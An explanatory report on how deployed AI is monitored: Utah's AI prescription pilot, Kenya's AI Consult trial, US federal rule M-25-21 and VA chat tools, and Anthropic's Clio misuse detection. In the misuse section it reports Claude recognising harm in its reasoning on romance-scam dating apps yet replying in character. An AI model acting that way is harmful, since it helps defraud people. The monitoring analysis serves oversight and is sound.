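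Utah's best reply, according to the memo, is that doctors covering for a colleague already often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that most states let pharmacists issue some refills from dispensing records alone. The office admits that there are no precise national figures on how thorough these reviews are. It also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets. The pilot doesn't measure how often ordinary renewals are wrong, so it can't show whether the AI is better or worse.

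Supporters also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. The estimate covers every reason for not taking them. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription, including its cost. Faster renewals would solve only some of those difficulties.

Liability is unsettled as well. According to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy that covers the AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in the article that courts have not yet decided whether the company is as responsible as a prescribing doctor would be. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six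 months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot, and its slides later listed updated terms. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA.

Utah has since extended the approach. A Utah Department of Commerce summary describes an agreement with Legion for psychiatric drugs, which also begins with 250 reviewed requests and refers cases with any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy to a clinician. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 there were also pilots with Nolla and August AI. Each company will have to build its own safety record, since 250 good decisions by one system are not evidence that another is safe.

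### Kenya: a second opinion for clinicians

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Many of its patients see a clinical officer, who works independently, much like a nurse practitioner. Penda first tried software with fixed decision trees, which couldn't cover the variety of cases, and then an early language-model assistant. The assistant's successor, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes at key points in the visit. According to OpenAI, the tool shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns, and red for a possible safety problem. The clinician has to read red alerts but still makes the decision about the patient's care.

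*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Independent physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits and looked for errors in history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

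The researchers estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000, or 5.5% and 7% of about 400,000 annual visits. If 5.5 percentage points is a 16% reduction in diagnostic errors, the physicians must have found such errors in about a third of visits without the tool. The same reasoning gives treatment errors in more than half. Many of these errors can't have done much harm, because at follow-up only 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

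The physicians also judged the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. If a clinician asked about a fever but didn't record it, the physicians could count that as an error, and a prompt to record it would seem to have prevented one. Some of the improvement may be in documentation, though better notes are less likely to explain a change from the wrong drug to the right one.

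### Counting ignored warnings

Penda also tracked how often a visit ended with the warning still red, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software can calculate this every day without a physician grading anything. In the early weeks the rate was about 35–40% among clinicians with the tool, so installing it had not been enough to change their behaviour. Penda responded with coaching, support from colleagues who already used the tool well, and feedback on each clinician's own figures. The rate then fell to about 20%.

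Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes without the tool's prompting. This complicates later monitoring, because a drop in warnings could mean that clinicians have improved or that an update has made the model less sensitive. Penda could tell which by running the new model on stored notes from before the update.

The rate also doesn't measure whether a clinician was right to ignore a warning. Suppose 100 visits produce 40 red warnings, 10 of them mistaken. A clinician who rejects those 10 and acts on the other 30 has a rate of 10%, while one who obeys every warning has a rate of zero but makes 10 unnecessary changes. Coaching clinicians to lower the rate could therefore do harm unless someone also reads a sample of both ignored and obeyed warnings.

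### The randomised trial

A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 tested whether AI Consult benefits patients. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, had launched the trial the previous year. According to ReachMD, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the trial included more than 9,600 patients, and that the tool was safe and improved decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. Antibiotic-related costs were lower with the tool.

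The trial can't rule out a useful benefit or a moderate harm. With about 4,800 patients in each group, the 95% range for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. The true range is wider because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With about 93 patients per clinician, the range is roughly 40% wider if differences between clinicians account for just 1% of the variation in outcomes.

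Better decisions may also have little effect on a rare outcome. If one diagnostic error in 50 led to a treatment failure, preventing 5.5 errors per 100 visits would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.9%. Detecting even a larger fall, to 1.8%, would take about 73,000 patients in each group. The medical reference service epocrates reports that detecting modest gains in such a setting would need more than 100,000 patients, and that future trials may have to measure quality of care instead.

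Averages hide individual cases that can matter a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a congenital defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect. A failure rate would barely change whether the tool helped one such child or harmed one with bad advice.

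### Reviewing every case or comparing two groups

Utah's full review can catch a dangerous renewal before the patient takes the drug, and it tests the AI's own decisions. Clinicians in Kenya could overrule the tool, so neither study there shows how safe GPT-4o would be treating patients alone. But only a comparison group can show whether care improves, so even a complete count of the Utah AI's errors would not show whether the same patients would have been safer with a doctor.

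Utah could compare the AI with doctors and still keep its staged release. It could randomly assign patients who request a renewal to the AI or to an ordinary telehealth doctor, and have independent doctors grade both sets of decisions without knowing who made them. The graders would need the patients' full records to notice anything the AI or the doctor had failed to ask about. If 2% of the doctors' renewals and 1% of the AI's were wrong, about 2,300 renewals in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about twice as many AI renewals as would be reviewed in Phases 1 and 2, even if every request led to a renewal.

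## Chatbots for government staff: the US federal monitoring rule and the veterans' health service

US federal agencies follow one general rule for the AI they use themselves, whereas Utah negotiates a separate agreement for each AI prescribing service. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the federal rule, known as M-25-21, on 3 April 2025 as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It replaced a Biden-era memo but kept many of the same safeguards. Charles Worthington, then chief AI officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told colleagues to keep doing what they were doing, "but go faster", in an email published by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025).

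### What M-25-21 requires

The rule's main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety, or access to things such as jobs, credit and government services. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. A use can still be high-impact if a person checks the output.

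For each high-impact use, an agency has to:

- test the system before using it, if necessary by sending questions to a supplier's model and examining the answers
- assess its likely benefits and harms, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it and a signature from the official who accepts the risk
- monitor it in use, through tests and periodic human review
- train the staff who operate it
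- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer the people affected a human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

Monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the way people use it. But the duty to test and review applies only "where feasible", and M-25-21 sets no interval, sample size or pass mark.

Agencies had one year, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

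### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what reporters learned when they contacted 28 agencies around the deadline.

| Department or agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation; had retired four others or returned them to development |
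| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
| Energy | Had reclassified both of its operating high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had one operating high-impact use, which did not yet meet every requirement |
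| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

NASA's spokesperson said its system had the proper safeguards, although the agency's inventory listed two as unfinished. VA's completed fields are better evidence of compliance, but they don't measure how well the systems work. VA gives accuracy figures for some systems. Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services*, mentions a tool that fills in forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. VA puts its accuracy at 98.12% and says it has helped with more than 181,000 forms. If the percentage counts whole forms, about 3,400 contained an error that a claims processor had to catch. If it counts individual answers, the number of faulty forms could be higher.

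Reclassifying a system removes the duty to monitor it. The Energy Department reclassified two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Reclassifying Copilot may have been correct, since much office work has no significant effect on anyone's rights or safety. But the agency that classifies a system is also the one that would have to test it, so it has an incentive to read the definition narrowly.

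The Small Business Administration listed no high-impact uses. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, disagreed in September. The agency was piloting a model to flag possible fraud in pandemic loans, but the model was missing from its inventory. Managers said the model was not high-impact, even though fraud detection in government services is on M-25-21's list. A certified pilot can be exempt from the minimum practices, but M-25-21 still requires the agency to track the certification centrally. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

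Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a document search tool that the department had classified as not high-impact anyway.

### Later guidance and wider waivers

M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The memo encourages agencies to use AI in hiring and interprets "principal basis" narrowly. An AI summary generally doesn't count as a principal basis if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and reaches a conclusion from them. If officials simply approve what the AI produces, its output does count, regardless of the written procedure. Agencies therefore have to know how carefully their staff check the AI's output in practice.

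The Department of Homeland Security went further with its own policy, which took effect in September. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including the ban on improper mass surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer needs no independent review and that waivers have no expiry date. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of that memo's minimum practices. Those conditions offer less protection for bans the department set itself.

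OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to create a way for staff to report language-model outputs that violate its principles. The principles require models to put accuracy and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty, according to Government Executive (2025). VA therefore had to set up this reporting route before its patient-safety system had a category for dangerous chatbot answers.

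### Two chat tools in veterans' hospitals

VA's inspector general (VA OIG) raised the problem on 15 January 2026 in a short memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the department's hospitals and clinics, lets staff enter patients' health information into two general-purpose chat tools: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff can copy the answers into a patient's record. The inspector general warned that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks.

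The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. It found that the department could not measure how much clinicians used the tools for patient care. Inspectors instead looked at 135 prompts (written instructions to the AI) that employees had shared in an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes. Nobody at VA centrally checked such prompts or the answers they produced.

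VA had not classified either tool as high-impact. Its AI leaders compared them to search engines and said users were responsible for checking the results. Yet VA did classify Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, and applied the required safeguards. The inspectors pointed out that most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job. They also rejected the comparison with search engines, because a chat tool writes new text while a search engine links to existing pages.

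The inspectors' argument is convincing, especially for summaries. A summary saves a doctor little time if the doctor has to reread a long record to check it. Without that check, the doctor may base treatment on the summary, which then comes close to being a principal basis for the decision.

VA's leaders could also cite M-25-21, which tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". But the memo also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, and a clinician working alone can't see whether colleagues across the country are getting the same wrong answer.

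The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interviews and documents. They gave it prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked its output against the originals.

### From a wrong summary to a change in the tool

Suppose a VA doctor pastes 40 pages of notes into a chat tool and asks for a summary. The summary lists warfarin, a blood thinner, among the patient's current medicines, although a cardiologist stopped it in March. The doctor notices the error because the patient mentions having stopped the drug.

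The doctor corrects the note, makes sure that nobody has acted on it, and files a report. VHA staff use the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which they share with the military. It also accepts reports of close calls like this one. At the time of the inspection, the system's list of causes did not include AI. VHA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked in 2025 for AI to be added but had received no formal decision. A safety manager might therefore file the case as a medication error without mentioning the chat tool.

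A useful report would include the prompt, the pasted notes, the answer, the time and the model version. Investigators can then run the same prompt on the same notes 20 times to see how often the error recurs, since the tool's answers vary. If six of the summaries wrongly list warfarin, the tool makes that error often with those notes.

Next, they look for the cause. The notes may contradict each other, the prompt may be too vague, the text may be too long for the tool to process fully, or the supplier may have changed the model. If the prompt is the cause, they could reword it to ask for the date of the latest entry on each medicine, then test the new wording on many patients' notes. If the model is the cause, VA can change VA GPT itself but has to ask Microsoft to fix Copilot Chat. In the meantime, VA can tell staff not to use the tool for medication lists.

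The people who receive the report also need regular contact with the people who run the tool. At VA, the patient-safety center's AI lead had met only once with the office responsible for digital health to discuss AI. VA's AI teams hosted libraries of prompts without curating them, so correcting one copy of a prompt would not have corrected the others.

Other patients may already have the same error in their records. VA had no way to identify notes written with AI, so investigators could not have searched for them. They can prevent a repeat by adding the warfarin case to a permanent set of tests run after every update. Telling the doctor what changed would also give staff a reason to report the next error.

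### Why voluntary reports miss most errors

The Joint Patient Safety Reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

This is very unlikely to mean that the tools made no mistakes. In a 2025 study cited by VA OIG, Asgari and colleagues found invented content in 1.5% of sentences in AI-written clinical notes. They rated 44% of these inventions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. At those rates, and assuming errors are independent, about one 20-sentence note in eight would contain a major invention. The rates for VA's tools may be quite different, because models and prompts vary. But at the same rates, if VA clinicians drafted even 100 such notes a day, more than 4,000 a year would contain a major invention. The study also found that the AI left out 3.5% of sentences with relevant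 clinical information, and these omissions are harder to spot because the note still reads well.

An error enters the count only if clinicians notice and report it and safety staff recognise the tool's role. In a hypothetical hospital, a chat tool writes 10,000 summaries a month, and 200 contain a serious error. Clinicians notice 100 of these but report only five, usually just correcting the text, which takes seconds. Safety staff recognise the tool's role in two. The official count is therefore 1% of the true number, and it leaves out all the errors that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to reach a patient.

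The trend in reports can also be misleading. If an update doubles the errors to 400, but clinicians have come to trust the tool and notice only a quarter of them, they will still notice 100 and report about five. If a training campaign doubles the share of noticed errors that staff report, the number of reports will rise even though the tool hasn't changed.

Checking a random sample of outputs would avoid much of this. Reviewers would compare each summary with the original notes, so they could find errors that the clinician missed, and they would know how many summaries they had checked. In the imaginary hospital, a monthly sample of 300 summaries would contain about six serious errors. Reviewing it would take 50 hours, at ten minutes per summary. The hospital would also have to save the prompts, notes and answers, and know which conversations were clinical.

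Voluntary reports would still help catch rare and severe errors, which a small sample will usually miss. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, recommends both ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting. In his hiring memo, Kupor also asks for sampling when officials rely on AI to check applicants' eligibility, even if the use is not high-impact.

### VA's response

After the January memorandum, VA gave the patient-safety center a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee. The center planned to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting system and to train staff to recognise and report AI errors. These changes should increase reports about AI, so VA will need another measure, such as sampling, to tell whether the tools are getting worse.

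VA accepted two of the June report's three recommendations and agreed with the third in principle. It promised to define how clinicians may use the chat tools and to introduce testing before use and ongoing monitoring. It also agreed to consider whether the safeguards for Ambient AI Scribe should apply to the chat tools. VA aims to do all of this by April 2027, a year after M-25-21's deadline and 15 months after the inspector general's warning.

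Copilot Chat could not search the web when the inspectors examined it, but VHA has since reported that it can. Web search may make its answers more up to date, but it may also introduce errors from unreliable websites. M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact systems for such changes, but VA had not classified Copilot Chat as high-impact.

VA's planned guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use. These could discourage reporting, because a doctor who found a dangerous error while using a chat tool in a forbidden way would have to admit the misuse to report the error. The Joint Commission recommends "blinded" reports, which would make it easier for that doctor to come forward.

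## Detecting misuse of general-purpose chatbots

VA must detect inappropriate use of its chat tools before it can penalise anyone for it. Detection is difficult with a general-purpose chatbot because each kind of misuse leaves different evidence.

| Kind of misuse | Example | Who is best placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use by outsiders | A scammer uses a public chatbot to write to victims | The supplier, which holds the conversations |
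| Forbidden or unapproved use by staff | A bank employee pastes customers' details into a personal chatbot account | The employer, because the request may break none of the supplier's rules |
| Use beyond the tested purpose | A loan officer asks a chatbot that the bank tested only for drafting emails whether an applicant can afford a loan | The employer, which knows what it tested |

Rao and colleagues put misuse under security monitoring, which fits the scammer better than the loan officer, who means no harm.

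Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study how people use its Claude models. A Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. They did this most often when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. The conversations came from consumer accounts, so they don't show what bank staff do at work.

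### How Clio works

The Stanford group used a tool that Anthropic first described in December 2024 under the name Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out to find patterns in millions of conversations without having people read them. The original version worked in five steps:

1. **Summarising.** A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
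2. **Grouping.** Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means assigns each list to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. **Naming.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description. It also arranges the groups into broader categories.
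4. **Removing private detail.** The software drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then rates each description for privacy and removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation.
5. **Human review.** Analysts explore the groups on a map or in a tree, and decide which ones to investigate.

In one example from a public dataset, a user asked for a caption for a video about marketing small businesses. Clio put the request in a group about social media captions, inside a broader category about digital marketing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

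When Anthropic looks for misuse, it doesn't apply the minimum group sizes or the privacy check on descriptions, because it needs to trace suspicious groups to particular accounts. A small number of authorised staff can then read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged.

### How accurate it was

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's steps by hand. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate, and the main fault was leaving out some requests in long conversations on several topics. Reviewers also checked 5,904 conversations that Clio had sorted into groups and found that, on average, about 3% of each group did not clearly belong there.

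To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about 18 harmful topics, the kind that matters most for detecting misuse. The researchers attribute part of the fall to poor test data, because Claude was reluctant to write such conversations, and part to overlap between the topics. Real conversations may also be harder to sort than ones Claude wrote to fit a topic.

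The researchers then used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers, the models that flag particular kinds of rule-breaking. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and they compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

In some of their disagreements with Claude, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers asking innocent security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does. The classifiers had also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role play on sensitive themes. But the researchers treated Claude's ratings as ground truth, so they would not have detected a mistake that Claude shared with the classifiers.

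### What misuse Clio exposed

In one large group of requests, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also exposed a network of accounts producing sexually explicit role play and several accounts reselling access to Claude.

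Anthropic also ran the tool when it expected surprises, such as after releasing a model that could operate a computer and in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

Clio detects patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't establish what a user intends, and a lack of suspicious groups doesn't rule out misuse. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treated its output as leads, and Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on it.

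Anthropic has since been more explicit that the results are easy to misread. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the instructions for naming groups favour "recall over precision", so they flag more conversations as concerning, including harmless ones. Ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question asks it to name one. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups only to understand what each category contains. A hospital that used the method on its own staff's prompts would need to measure misuse with fixed categories before telling a regulator how often it occurs.

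### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose a supplier screens a million conversations, of which 100 are misuse. A quick automated check catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. A slower, more careful check then examines only the flagged conversations. It catches 95% of the misuse among them and wrongly keeps the flag on 2% of the rest.

| | Misuse | Other conversations | Precision |
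|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the quick check | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Still flagged after the careful check | 94 | 200 | 32% |

With the quick check alone, about 99 in 100 flags are false, even though the detector sounds excellent. If a person needed ten minutes to read each conversation, reviewing all 10,098 flags would take nearly 1,700 hours. Adding the careful check reduces this to 49 hours but misses five more cases.

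Before any check, the odds that a conversation is misuse are about 1 to 10,000. A flag from the quick check multiplies the odds by 99% / 1%, or 99, raising them to about 1 to 101. A flag from the careful check then multiplies them by 95% / 2%, or 47.5, raising them to about 1 to 2.

An organisation can afford an expensive careful check because it runs on only a few conversations. At Clio's 2024 price, a quick check of a million conversations would cost about $490. A careful check costing a hundred times as much per conversation would add about $490 if it ran on the flagged 1%, or about $49,000 if it ran on all of them.

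The two checks need to make different mistakes, however. If the careful check is a similar model, both may wrongly flag a description of a sword fight. If the careful check kept 20% of the quick check's false alarms instead of 2%, about 2,000 innocent conversations would remain and precision would be only 4.5%. The supplier can also only measure the 99% on known kinds of misuse, so the detector may do worse on new ones.

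### What developers' misuse reports show

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each designed to detect a particular kind of violation. It also compares uploaded images with a database of known child abuse images and takes reports from users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists tips from partners and public sources. Schneier's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes AI as a "force multiplier" for OpenAI's investigators.

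Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including espionage, influence operations and fraud. One group ran dating apps on which Claude played invented people, who outnumbered real ones by about three to one. Claude wrote around 2.36 million messages in two weeks. As with the search-engine spam, investigators could not have recognised the fraud from any one exchange, because each looked like ordinary role play. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but replied in character anyway. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies.

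Sharing information matters because each supplier may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and that the people behind it may use different AI models at different stages. Case studies like these can't show how common misuse is or how much goes undetected, and Anthropic describes its own cases as the most notable and novel.

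Anthropic's ban totals cover far more accounts. They come from its transparency reports of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
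| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

The table doesn't give the rate of wrongful bans. The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.4% of the total, but some wrongly banned users probably never appealed. If unappealed bans had been wrong as often as appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That figure is probably much too high, because an innocent user has more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having new reviewers re-examine a random sample of 1,000 bans. If they found ten mistakes,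 the rate would be about 1%, give or take 0.6 percentage points.

The number of bans is also a poor measure of how many people are involved. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Such networks may account for part of the jump in 2026, but the published totals don't separate fraud from other reasons for a ban. Those reasons can include breaches of Anthropic's commercial terms, so a clinic that relies on a chatbot should plan for losing its account by mistake.

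### What a regulated employer can see

If staff use an approved tool through company accounts, their employer can log each prompt and answer itself, with the user, the time and the model version, rather than rely on the supplier. It also needs a list of approved tools that specifies the tasks and kinds of data each one is for, so that a reviewer reading the log can tell which uses go beyond what the organisation tested.

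Unapproved use may be much easier to detect than crime, because it is more common. Suppose a bank's staff send 10,000 prompts a month to a chatbot approved for drafting emails, and 300 of them ask for help with lending decisions. A detector as good as the supplier's quick check would find 297 of these and wrongly flag 97 others. Three in four flags would be correct, compared with one in a hundred for the supplier. The bank could then block the use or, if staff clearly need it, test the chatbot for that purpose. To find uses it hadn't thought of, the bank could group the prompts by topic, as Clio does.

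US brokers have a further reason to keep logs. Securities rules require them to keep their business communications, generally for three years, including client emails drafted by a chatbot. It is less clear whether they must also keep the prompts and discarded drafts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, included a section on generative AI in its December 2025 annual oversight report. It pressed firms to clarify which AI material counts as a business record and to formalise how they review it, according to InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus* (2025). DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) adds that firms should adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use.

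PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations* reports that FINRA found in its examinations that firms' use of generative AI was growing faster than their controls, documentation and supervision.

Company logs don't cover employees' personal accounts, a gap that some participants in NIST's workshops described. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's advice to brokers, suggests reducing unsupervised use by training staff and giving them approved tools. This is likely to work better than a ban alone, because employees who find a chatbot useful will be tempted to keep using one.

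An employer can estimate how many employees use personal chatbot accounts for work without identifying them. It asks each employee to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 600 of 1,000 employees say yes, about 500 of those answers come from heads. The other 100 come from the roughly 500 employees who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff use personal accounts for work. Employees have less reason to lie because a "yes" may only mean that the coin landed heads, but the margin of error is wider, at about 6 percentage points instead of 2.5 for a direct question.

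### Company secrets in a rented chatbot

An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company used Moonshot's chatbot Kimi to help build an internal system. The engineer's prompts contained internal code and live login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

Anthropic found the engineer's data by accident while investigating a network of accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had been using the network's 5,380 fraudulent accounts to secretly forward some of its customers' requests to Claude, and passing off the answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so it has an interest in how the case is perceived, but it also had direct access to the requests.

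Anthropic doesn't say whether the employer had approved Kimi, so the engineer may not have broken any rule. A third company found the exposed credentials on its own servers, and the engineer had no way of knowing that the data had gone there. A list of approved tools would not have revealed the forwarding. A check on outgoing prompts might have limited the damage, because software can often recognise passwords and access keys by their format and block them before they leave the company.

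### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers. Tamkin and colleagues found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of raw conversations. The share fell to about 1.5% after the summarising step, and in a test on 5,000 conversations none of the final group descriptions contained any such information. However, a model did the checking, and it was right about 98% of the time on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

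Anthropic tells users that its employees have no access to raw conversations when they use Clio to study general patterns. This restriction addresses much of the privacy objection to such research, but it doesn't apply to searches for misuse, where authorised staff must be able to identify an account.

Critics also doubt the protection for research. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted. In its reply, Anthropic relies partly on an audit by privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from results the company published in August 2026. They identified no one, but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers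 the stronger attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward, and plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

Clio's safeguards depend on models following instructions, so nobody can prove how much they protect. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, propose a method from Google with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

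Here x and x′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, M is the method, and E is any result it might publish. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, a result that has a 1% chance of appearing without a particular conversation has at most a 2.7% chance of appearing with it. An outsider therefore learns little about whether that conversation was in the data.

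Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the size of each group and the number of times each keyword appears, much as the coin toss does in the staff survey. A model then writes the description from the keywords alone. The result is less detailed than Clio's. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers one conversation, not yet one user. For someone with ten conversations, the limit rises from e (about 2.7) to e¹⁰ (about 22,000), which is no real protection.

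Differential privacy can't solve the privacy problem in misuse detection, because it hides the contribution of any single conversation, and an investigator may need to find a particular one. The best protection here is to limit how many innocent conversations people read. In the example of a million conversations, the careful check cuts that number from 9,999 to 200.

Employers face the same choice with staff logs. In a hospital, these logs will also contain patients' details. Employers can tell staff in advance what the logs record, have software check prompts first, and restrict who may read the flagged ones. Record-keeping rules may prevent a broker from deleting its logs early, so it has to protect them for as long as those rules apply.

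## Yearly bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Employers also use AI to sort job applications, and a rejected applicant rarely learns what part the software played. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect on 5 July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI tools. An employer in the city may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an outside party has audited it within the past year.

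### What the law requires

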